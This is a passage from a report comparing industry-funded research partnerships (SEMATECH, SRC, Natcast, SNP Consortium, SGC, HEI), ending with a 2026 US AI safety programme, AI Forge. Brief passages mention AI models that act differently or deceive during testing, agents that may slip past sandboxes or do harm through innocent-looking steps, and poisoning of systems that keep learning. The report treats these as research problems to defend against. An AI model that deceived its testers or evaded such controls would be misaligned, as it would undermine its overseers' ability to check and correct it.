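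The companies also hold secrets that no government has classified, such as the training code and data that leading developers no longer disclose. Diffie and Hellman needed nothing from the NSA to do their work, but an academic who wants to examine the inside of a frontier model needs the developer's permission, and the developer can demand silence in return. NSDD-189 does not prevent this, because it restrains only the government and its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary work.

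The Study Group asked the NSA to give researchers an explanation and an independent appeal. An AI developer owes them neither, so a university has to negotiate for both before it accepts access to the model. The agreement could give the developer 60 days to remove its own confidential details, bar it from blocking a finding because it is embarrassing, and send disagreements to a panel that the developer does not control. Narrow terms like these would also make it easier to keep the export exemption.

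## SEMATECH and the Semiconductor Research Corporation

Chip makers guard their manufacturing methods about as closely as AI developers guard their training code. Yet in the 1980s, American chip companies began to fund research jointly. In 1982 they founded the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), which pays universities to study problems that many of the companies share. In 1987 they founded SEMATECH (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology") and sent their own engineers to work together in Austin, Texas.

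### What SEMATECH's members agreed to

Japan overtook the United States in chip production in 1985, and in early 1987 a Pentagon advisory panel warned that American weapons were coming to depend on foreign chips. The industry responded by forming SEMATECH. A 1984 law had already reduced the antitrust risk of joint research. SEMATECH soon had 14 members, including IBM, Intel, AT&T, Motorola and Texas Instruments. Together, the 14 had about 80% of American chip-making capacity. Foreign companies could not join.

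Congress authorised the Defense Department to give SEMATECH $100 million a year for five years, and the members had to provide at least half of its annual budget of about $200 million. The members also chose the research. DARPA oversaw the grant and attended board meetings but was not a member, and Congress limited the department's power to change the programme. In *Federal Research* (1992), the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, considered this industry leadership one of the main reasons SEMATECH worked well.

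Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, but never less than $1 million or more than $15 million a year. The limits made the dues much heavier for a small company than for a large one:

| Annual chip sales | Dues | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% |
| $1 billion | $10 million | 1% |
| $3 billion | $15 million | 0.5% |

The government may have paid slightly more than its half. Some members had government contracts that reimbursed their overheads, and GAO found that at least two had included part of their SEMATECH contributions in those overheads. If a company paid $10 million in dues and recovered a fifth this way, taxpayers would cover $2 million of the industry's share. A later GAO survey of all 14 members found this was not a major problem, but any partnership that matches private money with public money should check the source of the private money.

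More than half of SEMATECH's 400 or so technical staff were on loan from members, typically for two years. They were wary at first. William Spencer, who became SEMATECH's chief executive in 1990, remembered an engineer whose company had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet", according to a National Academies account. The engineers soon found that their companies had been working separately on the same problems and, in many cases, protecting similar trade secrets.

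The staff whom companies lent to SEMATECH also brought its results back with them. Executives said that SEMATECH's methods spread most easily through personal contact, and they rated the people their companies had sent very highly, which counters the worry that rivals will send their weakest people to such arrangements. Nearly all of the 19 returned engineers GAO interviewed would have accepted the assignment again.

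SEMATECH could not sell chips, and its members remained free to do any research on their own. Under its early rules, it licensed its findings only to members for the first two years, after which other American companies could license them for a nominal royalty. A supplier that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. These delays gave companies a reason to pay dues instead of waiting for the results.

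The suppliers hated the one-year rule because Japan bought 42% of the world's chip-making equipment in 1991 and they needed that market. That year SEMATECH replaced the rule with a right for members to order and receive new machines first. Suppliers could then sell to anyone, including the members' Japanese competitors. SEMATECH also dropped the two-year limit on licensing its findings.

### From manufacturing processes to equipment

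SEMATECH's founders planned to spend more than 80% of its budget in-house. They would build a complete chip factory, develop advanced manufacturing processes in it and show that the processes worked. DARPA doubted the plan. Before releasing any money in May 1988, it made SEMATECH promise to provide a detailed operating plan and spend at least 20% of the budget on outside research.

The plan lasted about a year. In 1989 an internal study found that members intended to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. If those suppliers failed, American chip makers would depend on Japanese machines, however good their own processes were. SEMATECH cut its work on processes and gave contracts to equipment makers instead. Its spending on such projects rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991. The factory it had built was then running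 at only about 60% of capacity, and GAO thought a cheaper one might have been enough.

GAO attributes the change to the suppliers' weakness. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994), in *SEMATECH and collaborative research*, add that the original manufacturing goals had proved hard to achieve. Equipment research was also much easier for rivals to share. A company's costs depend largely on its process, the exact sequence of steps and settings that turns a silicon wafer into working chips, and developing a joint process would have required members to reveal what they did best. But they all bought their equipment from outside suppliers and lost money when it broke down.

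In a typical project, SEMATECH and a supplier shared the cost of improving a machine. Engineers tested it in Austin, or sometimes on a member's production line, using methods that the members had agreed on. Previously a supplier might have had to pass different tests for every customer. After the supplier fixed the faults found in testing, each member bought the machine and used it in its own way. The suppliers had their own association, with a seat on SEMATECH's board. GAO interviewed 26 supplier executives, and 23 said that relations with the chip makers had improved since SEMATECH adopted guidelines in 1990 for working with suppliers.

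The closest equivalent in AI would be shared tools for testing models. Developers could jointly pay for a better method of detecting whether a model behaves differently during a test. Each developer could then use the method on its own models without showing the others how it trained them.

### The companies that left and the companies that never joined

SEMATECH lost some of its members over the change of direction. LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had given up developing advanced processes to hand out cash to equipment companies. This was a fair description. A company that had joined for help with its processes was now paying to improve machines that its competitors could also buy.

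Members had to give two years' notice before leaving. This protected ongoing projects from a sudden loss of money, but it could not make an unhappy member send its best engineers.

Smaller companies objected to the dues. GAO interviewed executives of ten chip makers outside SEMATECH, and most said they could not afford the $1 million minimum dues. Others, including Cypress Semiconductor, said they could not spare their best engineers for a year or more. A small company that joined might also have had little say in the research. The ten companies had generally gained little or nothing from SEMATECH's work, although five of the executives thought it was helping the American industry at least moderately.

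Lower dues might not have solved the problem. The president of VLSI Research, a market research company, pointed out that SEMATECH would face free-riding if outsiders got the same benefits as members. GAO suggested an associate membership that would give small companies access to part of the programme. Four of the executives wanted even less, saying that information about the research or access to seminars and technical papers would help them most.

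Some critics also objected more broadly to public subsidies for commercial technology. *DRAM Scam* (1992), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, called SEMATECH's record "a warning rather than a blueprint". The critics had some evidence. SEMATECH had set out to restore American leadership in chip manufacturing by the end of 1992, but GAO expected it only to reach parity with Japan in equipment by then. Japanese factories would still have lower costs, because a larger share of their chips worked.

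### What happened to members' research spending

Economists have studied whether SEMATECH led its members to do more research or just the same research more cheaply. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, called these possibilities "commitment" and "sharing". Under commitment, companies agree to pay for research that would benefit their rivals and that none would fund alone, so their total spending rises. Under sharing, they stop repeating one another's experiments, so their spending falls even though they learn just as much.

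Irwin and Klenow used the accounts of 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993. They compared SEMATECH members' research spending, as a share of sales, with that of other companies before and after SEMATECH began. They adjusted for each company's age, past spending and other lasting characteristics. The sample included only six of the 14 members, because it was limited to companies whose main business was semiconductors.

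Members' research spending rose after 1987, from 10.5% of sales to 11.4%, but other companies' spending rose much more, from 7.4% to 11.3%. After the adjustments, Irwin and Klenow estimated that SEMATECH had reduced its members' spending by about 1.4% of sales. The six members' sales were $20.7 billion in 1991, so the reduction came to about $300 million a year. They took this as evidence that members were sharing research, and argued that companies have a strong incentive to do so without a subsidy because it saves them money.

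In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang (2003) re-examined this study and found serious problems. They had some of the original data and the same software, but could not reproduce many of the results. The published article had switched the figures for two measures of research spending. It also reported one estimate as a fall of about one percentage point, when the fall was really about a hundredth of a point. A dozen of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making semiconductors.

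Flamm and Wang removed unsuitable companies, added others and extended the data to 1998. Estimates that gave larger companies more weight still mostly showed a fall in members' spending, but the margins of error were wide and the results changed with the choice of companies and years. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending "somewhat". The $300 million figure is therefore much less certain than it looks.

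They also disputed what a fall in spending would mean. Sharing can make new research worthwhile. Suppose two companies both need the same $30 million of preliminary research before each can start its own $20 million project, and each project would bring in $45 million. Alone, each company would lose $5 million, so neither begins. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $35 million and makes a profit of $10 million, and their total spending rises from nothing to $70 million. A subsidy could be justified whether sharing raises or lowers spending, depending on how much the research is worth to everyone else, which neither study measured.

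### Returns to members, and the industry's recovery

Some members were sure that SEMATECH had paid off. Intel, which contributed about $17 million a year, believed better production had saved it $200 million to $300 million. Link and Finan, in *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research*, noted there were hardly any detailed case studies of what companies gained from such ventures. With the economist David Teece, they calculated the return on a sample of SEMATECH projects completed by April 1993. Members had never consistently tracked the value of those projects, so the calculation relied on the members' own estimates. Where a company would not give one, the economists counted the benefit as zero, which probably made the calculated return too low.

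Share prices offer a more independent measure. In a 1996 doctoral dissertation, which Flamm and Wang summarise, John Horrigan studied how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical progress. Shares rose strongly for members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but hardly moved for members that mainly sold chips, such as Intel. Some companies outside SEMATECH also seemed to benefit. One possible explanation is that better equipment made chips cheaper for everyone, so chip buyers kept much of the gain.

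American chip makers regained the lead from Japan by the mid-1990s, and many people in the industry gave SEMATECH some of the credit. It probably helped the equipment makers, but nobody has shown that it caused the wider recovery. Profits began to recover in 1988, when SEMATECH had barely started work. The dollar had fallen, which made American chips cheaper abroad, and a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition. Demand was also moving from memory chips, where Japan was strong, to microprocessors, where Intel was strong. Even Spencer acknowledged these other causes, but he maintained that SEMATECH had clearly played a part.

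The best evidence in SEMATECH's favour is that its members paid more once it gave up its federal subsidy. It announced the decision in 1994, and the subsidy ended in 1996. By 2003 it had 13 members, five of them foreign. Flamm and Wang call the members' continued payments the one certain finding about SEMATECH. The payments show that membership was worth the price to the companies, but not that SEMATECH had needed $100 million a year from taxpayers for so long. The subsidy may have mattered most at the start, when members were still guarding their information from one another.

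### Universities and the Semiconductor Research Corporation

SEMATECH worked on problems that its members could solve within two or three years. The SRC pays for earlier-stage research, which Arrow predicted companies would neglect. According to the National Academies, the semiconductor industry spent $14 billion on research and development in 2000, or 14% of its sales, but was less inclined to fund basic research.

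The SRC is a non-profit intermediary. Companies pay it membership fees, and it signs the contracts with universities, so a professor deals with one sponsor instead of a dozen. In its core programme, members' engineers write a list of research needs and the SRC invites short proposals. The members ask for full versions of the ones they like, then vote on which to fund. Academics decide how to research the problems the companies have chosen.

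Larger centres give academics more freedom. In the late 1990s the SRC set up a subsidiary, the Microelectronics Advanced Research Corporation, to run the Focus Center Research Program. Companies and the Defense Department jointly funded university centres, each of which brought together professors from several universities to work on a broad theme for years at a time. The sponsors chose the themes, and the professors proposed the research and led the centres. DARPA has funded each successor programme. The current one, JUMP 2.0, began in 2023 with seven centres and a five-year plan, and covers subjects such as computer memory, communications and packaging several chips together.

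This pooling lets a company use all of a centre's results while paying a small part of its budget, and it gives DARPA research that manufacturers have already said they want. The drawback is that an idea which threatens all the members' existing products may find no supporters among them. DARPA's presence helps because the agency has no chip sales to protect.

The university normally owns the inventions, and members receive a non-exclusive, royalty-free licence to use them, so they don't have to wait to negotiate a separate one. The university therefore cannot sell an exclusive licence to a member's competitor. Researchers can publish their work, but members usually see it sooner, through reports and regular reviews. Members pay mainly for this early access, which is similar to the right to receive SEMATECH's machines first.

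To use a new invention, a member may also need background IP, such as an older patent that the university owns, so partners should look for such patents before the research starts.

Students are the most important link between the companies and the universities. Members assign engineers to follow individual projects and advise the students working on them. The students present their results to member companies at reviews and at an annual conference, Techcon, where they also meet recruiters. Many go on to work for members, and bring knowledge that would not be in a report. In chip research, a company may value the chance to hire these students more than any particular patent. AI safety would gain from the same arrangement, but a student who hopes for a job at a developer may hesitate to publish an embarrassing finding about its model.

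Overheads are harder to pool than research money. The overhead rates a university negotiates with the government do not bind companies, so it has to negotiate a rate for the companies' share separately. Suppose a centre has direct costs of $5 million, with $2 million covered by public money and the rest by companies, and its real overheads are 50% of direct costs. If the government paid the full rate but the companies paid only 25%, the university would be $750,000 short. A single rate for the whole pool would prevent arguments over whose money had paid for which experiment, but if that rate was too low, somebody would still have to cover the difference.

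### Natcast and the risk of a single funder

The 2022 CHIPS and Science Act required the Commerce Department to set up a National Semiconductor Technology Center as a public-private consortium. The department developed the centre itself, then handed it to Natcast, a non-profit created in 2023 to run it. In the last week of the Biden administration, the department signed an agreement to give Natcast up to $7.4 billion.

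On 25 August 2025 the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, cancelled the agreement. The Commerce Department announced that Natcast had been created illegally, that the agreement was therefore invalid and that the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology would run the centre from that day. Federal law prohibits agencies from setting up corporations without permission from Congress, and the department argued that Natcast was such a corporation. The Star's *US Commerce voids Biden's $7.4 billion semiconductor research grant deal* (2025) reports that Lutnick also called Natcast a "slush fund" for Biden loyalists.

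The law had called for a consortium, and KJZZ's *Trump administration claws back funds from $1.1 billion ASU semiconductor facility* (2025) reports that lawmakers who worked on it wanted scientists to have a say in running the centre. But the law did not name Natcast, so a later administration could argue that Congress had never approved it. The decision also took funding from a research facility planned at Arizona State University, a partner that had no part in the dispute over Natcast's legal status.

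By November the department had closed Natcast and was taking a "venture-capital approach" to the centre's money, according to Zhang (2025) in *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*. Investing in companies for a return is a very different aim from paying for research that rivals can share.

Natcast was legally separate from the government, but it had little protection when the government changed its mind. SEMATECH started from a stronger position. Companies founded it, and Congress authorised grants to it by name four months later. Its members always paid at least half of the budget, so it could carry on with their money when federal funding ended. The SRC is also less exposed than Natcast, because it would still have the companies' fees and its core programme if DARPA withdrew from the university centres.

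An intermediary for AI safety research would need similar protection. Money from several sources and explicit approval from the legislature would help, though neither would guarantee its survival. It could also keep enough in reserve to pay its students and finish experiments under way if one funder left.

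## The Structural Genomics Consortium and the Health Effects Institute

The Semiconductor Research Corporation's members see research early, and SEMATECH's members used to get its results two years before anyone else. Companies in two other industries have paid for university research without getting either privilege. The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC), which drug companies fund together with governments and charities, takes no patents and releases its results to everyone at once. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) uses vehicle makers' money to fund studies of whether exhaust fumes harm people, and publishes the results whether or not they favour the companies. The SGC's rules mostly concern who owns results, while HEI's are meant to make people trust findings about its funders' own products.

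### Why drug companies paid to prevent patents

The SGC had a precedent in the 1990s, when large drug companies began to fear other companies' patents on human genes. Small biotechnology companies were sequencing gene fragments in bulk and trying to patent them, often before anyone knew what the genes did. By early 1994 Human Genome Sciences had filed for patents on 9,900 sequences, and a competitor, Incyte, claimed to have filed for 40,000 more. A drug company might soon need licences from many owners before it could sell a single medicine.

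*The commercial roots of the genomic commons* (Sturdy, 2025) describes two responses. SmithKline Beecham made a $125 million deal for exclusive access to Human Genome Sciences' collection of gene fragments. Merck instead gave academic researchers an initial $10 million to sequence the same kind of fragments and publish the sequences before anyone could patent them.

In 1997 the contest moved to single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), places in the genome where people's DNA differs by a single letter. Researchers hoped SNPs would lead to new tests and treatments. Abbott Laboratories announced it would invest up to $45 million in Genset, a French company, to build private SNP databases and patent the valuable entries. Two months later, after a discussion led by a Merck executive, advisers to the American government's genome programme decided to create a public database.

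Thirteen drug and technology companies founded the SNP Consortium in 1999 with public and charitable funders. It cost more than $50 million, and companies paid most of it, according to *Openness as infrastructure*.

The consortium filed patent applications that it never meant to turn into patents, because publishing each SNP would not have been enough to keep it free for anyone to use. American law at the time gave a patent to the first person to invent something, so a company could read the published data and claim to have found the same SNP earlier. The consortium also wanted to locate each SNP on the genome before releasing it, and somebody else might file during the wait.

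1. Academic laboratories found a SNP, and the consortium filed an application to establish the date.
2. The researchers worked out where the SNP lay on the genome.
3. The consortium released the data to members and outsiders at the same time.
4. It gave up its claim to a patent through a procedure, since abolished, that put an application on the public record without giving anyone the right to exclude others.

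Suppose the consortium found a SNP in March and published it in June. A rival that filed for a patent in May would have filed before the publication but after the consortium's own application. To win the patent, the rival would have had to prove that it found the SNP before March.

The SNP Consortium planned to find 300,000 SNPs in two years. It had released 1.4 million by the end of 2001 and eventually released 1.8 million. By 2005, Sturdy writes, even its most confident commercial competitors had conceded that they might as well publish their own SNPs.

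Sturdy argues that drug companies came to favour open data only when biotechnology companies threatened their position, and not out of public spirit, as the usual account has it. In the 1960s the same industry had practically boycotted patents held by the National Institutes of Health because the agency would not grant exclusive licences. He is probably right about the motive, but selfishness is not a serious weakness in a funder, since Merck had a good commercial reason to keep paying for as long as somebody else might own what it needed.

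### How the Structural Genomics Consortium works

The SGC, founded in 2003, took a similar approach to proteins. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, and chemists can design a suitable molecule more easily if they know the protein's three-dimensional shape. Finding that shape can be slow and expensive, and many proteins turn out to be useless as drug targets.

The consortium has run laboratories at six universities, including Toronto, Oxford and North Carolina, and worked with scientists at nine global drug companies, according to *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships*. Companies, governments and charities such as the Wellcome Trust fund it. Patient groups have also joined. *Accelerating target discovery using pre-competitive open science* (Low, Bountra and Lee, 2016) describes a partnership with Myeloma UK, a bone marrow cancer charity.

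A company that joins can nominate proteins for the SGC to study. Competitors could infer from a nomination which disease the company is working on, so the SGC takes nominations in confidence and works from a combined list of all its funders' requests. When its scientists have found a protein's shape, they put it in a public database, and the company that asked for it sees it at the same time as everyone else.

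An early look would let that company start designing and patenting molecules before its rivals knew the shape. But it would also make the rivals less willing to pay, and governments and charities could fairly object to subsidising one company's head start.

The SGC has similar reasons for taking no patents. *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way*, an article in favour of the model, argues that it let public and private funders pool their money, share the risk and avoid duplicating work. The SGC has also handed out tens of thousands of DNA clones and thousands of chemical samples with hardly any transaction costs, whereas a university that held patents might have wanted to negotiate a licence for each one. The host universities give up possible royalties and the rights that the Bayh-Dole Act would normally give an American university over federally funded inventions. Companies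 can still patent the drugs they develop with the SGC's results, and they expect to make their money from those drugs.

These rules do nothing to prevent free-riding. A company that pays nothing gets the same structures on the same day as one that has paid for years. Members pay for a say in which proteins are studied first and for regular contact with the scientists. This is worth the money to a company with unusual interests, but one that wants the same proteins as its competitors could let them pay. Public and charitable money makes the arrangement less vulnerable to free-riding.

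AI developers might also value confidential nominations, because a company that asks for research on how models deceive their testers may reveal that its own model does so.

### What the consortium has produced, and what companies keep back

By 2013 the SGC had produced 1,195 protein structures, 98 antibodies, and 17 chemical probes and similar tools. A chemical probe is a small molecule that acts on a particular protein and is used to see what that protein does. The research institute RAND Europe and the Institute on Governance evaluated the SGC in 2014. They collected views on its strengths and weaknesses and tried to distinguish its immediate output from its later effects on research and health.

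That distinction matters because a count of structures does not measure how many of them other laboratories would have found anyway, or how many led to a medicine. The hundreds of academic papers that report using the SGC's materials are better evidence, since they at least show that other scientists found the work useful.

Sceptics object, largely correctly, that companies share only what they do not compete on. Drug companies keep the molecules they hope to sell, and much of the SGC's work is on proteins that few people have studied. Alan Williamson, the Merck executive behind the public SNP database, defended open gene data by arguing that research tools were generally "pre-competitive" for drug companies. Sturdy adds that the resulting commons is part of a system that the largest companies dominate, and should not be confused with the public good.

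But shared money is likely to achieve most on the neglected proteins, because a company has little reason to study them alone. Companies have also become willing to share more. The SGC began with structures and moved on to probes, which are closer to drugs. In its fourth funding phase it developed what *The SGC beyond structural genomics* calls Target Enabling Packages, which combine the materials, tests and data chemists need to start looking for a useful compound.

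Companies have since contributed their own knowledge and materials to Target 2035, an effort to create a research tool for every human protein. Ackloo, Antolin and colleagues (2023), who include scientists from Bayer and Janssen, report on these contributions in *Target 2035*.

### The Health Effects Institute and its two sponsors

Drug companies generally do not mind what shape a protein has, but vehicle makers care a great deal whether researchers find that exhaust fumes kill people.

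In the 1970s, vehicle makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disagreed about the health research behind new emissions limits, and each had reason to doubt studies the other had paid for. In 1980 they set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to produce research that both would accept. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor. The vice-chairman was Donald Kennedy, who later resigned as president of Stanford after the dispute over the university's overheads.

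In *Producing Credible Science for Decisions*, HEI's president explained the institute's design to Congress (Greenbaum 2012). The EPA and industry each provide half of the core funding. In 2000, the industry half came from 28 companies that made or sold vehicles and engines. Industry and the head of the EPA must both approve the board's members. No current employee of a sponsor can sit on the board or the scientific committees.

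A typical study goes through the following steps.

1. HEI consults its sponsors and others, and writes a five-year plan.
2. Its Research Committee invites proposals on a topic from the plan. Outside experts assess them, the committee chooses, and the board gives final approval.
3. A university team does the research under the Research Committee's supervision.
4. The team writes a full report, including any results that showed no effect.
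5. A separate Review Committee, which has had nothing to do with the study, examines the report. At least two biostatisticians take part, and HEI's contract with the team lets it demand the underlying data.
6. HEI publishes the report together with the Review Committee's commentary.

The two committees are separate because people who have chosen and supervised a study are likely to want it to succeed. A journal's reviewers are also independent, but they rarely have a contractual right to the data, and readers seldom see their reviews. HEI takes no position on what the government should do about the results.

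HEI does not exclude scientists just because they have worked for industry or received money from the EPA. Greenbaum argued that a strict rule would rule out some of the best experts, and that only a real and current conflict of interest should disqualify someone. This is sensible in a small field, but outsiders then have to trust HEI's judgement of what counts as a conflict.

### Checking two studies with confidential data

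In its best-known project, HEI checked two studies that it had not commissioned. Both had examined whether death rates were higher in American cities with more fine-particle pollution. These particles are less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to reach deep into the lungs. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years from the mid-1970s. The American Cancer Society study followed 552,138 adults in 154 cities from 1982 to 1989 and had fine-particle measurements for 50 of those cities.

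In 1997 the EPA used these results to support its first limits on fine particles. The limits would be expensive, and critics in industry and Congress wanted to see the data, arguing that federally funded research should be public. But the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* recounts that opponents of the EPA called this "secret science".

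Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis and agreed to open their data to whichever analysts it chose. HEI's board appointed an expert panel under Arthur Upton, a former director of the National Cancer Institute. The panel held a competition and selected a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. An advisory board of scientists and interested parties suggested questions early on but did not do the analysis. A different panel then reviewed the finished work, and HEI published that panel's commentary and a response from the original researchers in the same volume.

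Krewski's team first checked a sample of the original records and repeated the calculations. They found a few errors in how the original researchers had coded or included participants, but correcting them made no material difference to the findings. The Health Effects Institute published the results in *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000).

| | Six Cities | American Cancer Society |
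|---|---|---|
| Gap in fine particles between the cleanest and dirtiest city (micrograms per cubic metre) | 18.6 | 24.5 |
| Relative risk of death, original study | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Relative risk of death, reanalysis | 1.28 | 1.18 |

A relative risk of 1.28 means the death rate was 28% higher in the dirtiest city than in the cleanest, after adjustment for differences such as smoking. The pollution gap differed between the two studies, so their results are easier to compare for an equal increase in pollution. If each extra microgram raises the death rate by the same proportion, an increase of 10 micrograms raises it by about 14% in the Six Cities reanalysis and about 7% in the other. The team reproduced both studies closely, but the size of the effect was still uncertain by a factor of two.

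The second part of the project tested whether other reasonable methods would give a different answer. The team added information that the original researchers had collected but not used, such as exercise and marital status. For the Six Cities study, it accounted for changes in smoking and body weight over time. For the Cancer Society study, it added facts about each city, including income, temperature and the number of hospital beds. Most of these changes had very little effect on the results.

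A few tests weakened the link between fine particles and death. When the team accounted for the fall in pollution during the Six Cities study, the association dropped substantially but remained statistically significant. In the larger study, the association shrank when the team adjusted for population change or sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. Neighbouring cities also tend to have similar pollution and death rates, and treating them as independent can make a result look more certain than it is. When the team allowed for this similarity, the association shrank too.

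The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible for the extra deaths. HEI's reviewers agreed and warned that no single study of this kind could establish a cause. The reanalysis strongly supported the original researchers' honesty and calculations, but only moderately supported the claim that fine particles themselves caused the deaths.

The reanalysis came three years after the EPA issued its limits, so it cannot have caused them, but it made the evidence behind them much harder to dismiss. Krewski and others later extended the Cancer Society study to 18 years of data. According to the Health Effects Institute's *Extended Follow-Up and Spatial Analysis of the American Cancer Society Study*, the study has been central to setting American fine-particle standards. In February 2024 the EPA lowered its annual limit from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9.

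### Critics of the reanalysis and of the institute

The Fox News opinion column *The EPA's Secret Science* complained that the reanalysis could not repair bad data. The American Cancer Society had sent 70,000 volunteers to question their friends, families and neighbours about their health, and nobody had verified the answers. This is a fair point, because an audit can show that a computer file matches a questionnaire but not that the person told the truth. Still, careless answers could explain the result only if they were related to how polluted each city was. The Six Cities researchers, who had recruited their own participants, also found an association.

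Other critics have argued that the team should have used better pollution measurements for the Cancer Society study. The team could not audit the original measurements, so it built its own set from historical records and got essentially the same results.

The reanalysis did not end the complaints about secret science. People who distrusted Harvard's researchers still could not see the data and now had to trust the team HEI had chosen. But publishing the records would have broken a promise to thousands of participants, and a check by outsiders with full access was far better than no check. AI developers could make a similar case for letting an outside team examine a model they will not release.

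HEI's independence also has limits. Its five-year plans respond to its sponsors' needs, so a question that neither the EPA nor the industry wants to ask may never reach the Research Committee. HEI says it takes no policy positions, but when the EPA lowered its limit in 2024, HEI published the headline "Robust scientific evidence supports EPA's new air quality standard". Although the headline was about evidence, it came close to endorsing the standard.

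In its favour, HEI has corrected its own work in public. In 2002, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Health Canada found a problem with the statistical model used in most studies of daily pollution and illness, including a large national study that HEI had funded. HEI's *Revised Analyses of Time-Series Studies of Air Pollution and Health* (2003) reworked that study and others that the EPA had selected.

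HEI's credibility probably depends less on its committees than on its two main sponsors wanting different things. A biased study would probably anger at least one of them. Funding from several rival car makers would not provide the same protection, because Ford and Toyota compete for customers but would both benefit if exhaust turned out to be harmless. Rival AI developers similarly share an interest in findings that their models are safe.

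### HEI's money in 2025 and 2026

HEI's balance between public and private funding has become less steady. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) includes accounts for the year to June 2025.

| Source | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for air-pollution research | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
| Industry | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
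| Other | $1.0 million | $0.6 million |
| Total | $13.0 million | $13.3 million |

The EPA still provided more than half of HEI's income, but most of its money went to research on oil and gas production instead of the original air-pollution programme. The industry figure does not separate vehicle makers from other corporate supporters, which include ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute, so the exact balance of funding within the air-pollution programme is unclear.

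HEI spent $2.5 million more than it received that year, and its net assets fell to $5.9 million. All of the fall was in money that donors had set aside for particular purposes, so it was less serious than it looks. HEI's unrestricted reserves rose slightly, to $2.1 million, though that would cover less than two months of its spending.

In September 2025 the EPA awarded HEI a new grant of $15 million for air-pollution research until August 2030, according to HigherGov, a database of federal awards. That averages $3 million a year, more than HEI received in the year to June 2025. But the grant is well below the $25 million over five years reported in Environmental Protection's *EPA Awards $25M to Support HEI Research on Air Quality* (2011), even before adjusting for inflation. HEI expects the new grant to help pay for 20 to 40 studies.

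Universities that receive this money can charge no more than "30% of their expenditures" for overheads. If "expenditures" means total spending, the cap equals about 43% of direct costs, close to what the National Institutes of Health pays on average. If it means direct costs only, many universities will have to cover the shortfall themselves.

The EPA has also decided to close its Office of Research and Development, which *HEI Sponsors* lists among the Health Effects Institute's supporters. A Senate committee ordered the agency to stop, but S&P Global notes that such orders are generally not binding unless Congress writes them into the law. The new grant comes from the Office of Air and Radiation, which includes the staff who work on air-quality standards. HEI's public funding continues into 2026, but it now comes from the part of the EPA with the most direct interest in its findings.

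## AI Forge, the American programme of 2026

The agencies behind AI Forge also have a direct interest in its findings, because most of them belong to the armed forces or intelligence services and intend to use AI themselves. DARPA and the NSF announced the programme on 1 June 2026 and run it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI. University teams are to do the research with models and computing power from frontier AI companies. A non-profit, Riverside Research, handles the contracts.

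### Fifteen problems from one workshop

The programme's three research areas come from *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House strategy of July 2025. Interpretability is the study of how to make a model's behaviour and decisions understandable to people. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended under deliberate attack.

The third area, AI control, covers ways to make a system reliably do what its operators intend and to correct it quickly when it does not. Many safety researchers use the term more narrowly, for measures that would keep a system safe even if it were working against its operators. DARPA's definition includes those measures and also covers training a model to recognise when a task is beyond its abilities and ask for help.

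DARPA drew up most of the detailed problems at a workshop it held in January 2026 with eight frontier AI companies. The chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies also attended. DARPA also consulted the people who wrote the Action Plan. It does not name the companies, and its accounts of the workshop mention no universities, so academics seem to have had little part in choosing the problems. The list has 15 problems, five in each area, and DARPA plans to revise the list every six months.

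One problem is explaining a failure that appears only after an AI agent has taken many steps. Suppose an agent that orders spare parts for an air base reads a mislabelled stock list on Monday and orders the wrong parts on Friday. An investigator who examined only Friday's decision would find it sensible. The investigator could rerun the week with the list corrected and see whether the agent still made the mistake. But a run of several thousand steps has several thousand possible causes, and the agent may not make the same choices twice. DARPA wants tools that can find the cause without access to the model's internals, using continuous monitoring and records that an auditor can verify.

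Another problem concerns sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can do. DARPA asks researchers to assume the agent may be untrustworthy. For example, a sandbox must prevent an agent that handles files at several levels of classification from carrying secrets between levels, and must prevent an automated scientist from starting a dangerous experiment.

Approving every action before it happens would be safest, but slow. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and each check takes two seconds, the checks add more than five and a half hours. If only the riskiest 1% of actions have to wait, the checks add a little over three minutes, and the operators can inspect a sample of the rest afterwards. The researchers then have to identify the risky actions, which is difficult because an agent could do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent.

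A third problem is the security of systems that keep learning while in use, and it shows why it matters who writes the list of problems. An air-defence system that learns from each day's radar data could adapt quickly to new conditions, but an enemy could also train it, over several weeks, to ignore a certain kind of aircraft. DARPA wants ways to tell such an attack from a real change in air traffic, and to remove the effect of bad data without retraining the whole model.

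DARPA states that the operational benefits of this kind of learning outweigh the risks. Many safety researchers would want to test that claim before relying on it, and might find that some systems should not learn while in use. A team could still report such a finding, but it would contradict the premise of the problem the team had been paid to solve.

### From an abstract to a demonstration

DARPA began by finding out which universities were interested. In a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), it gave them three weeks in June to describe their researchers, computers and links with the defence industry. Each university could submit only one response, authorised by a senior administrator. At the University of Colorado Boulder, for instance, the central research office gathered material from across the campus. DARPA received nearly 130 responses.

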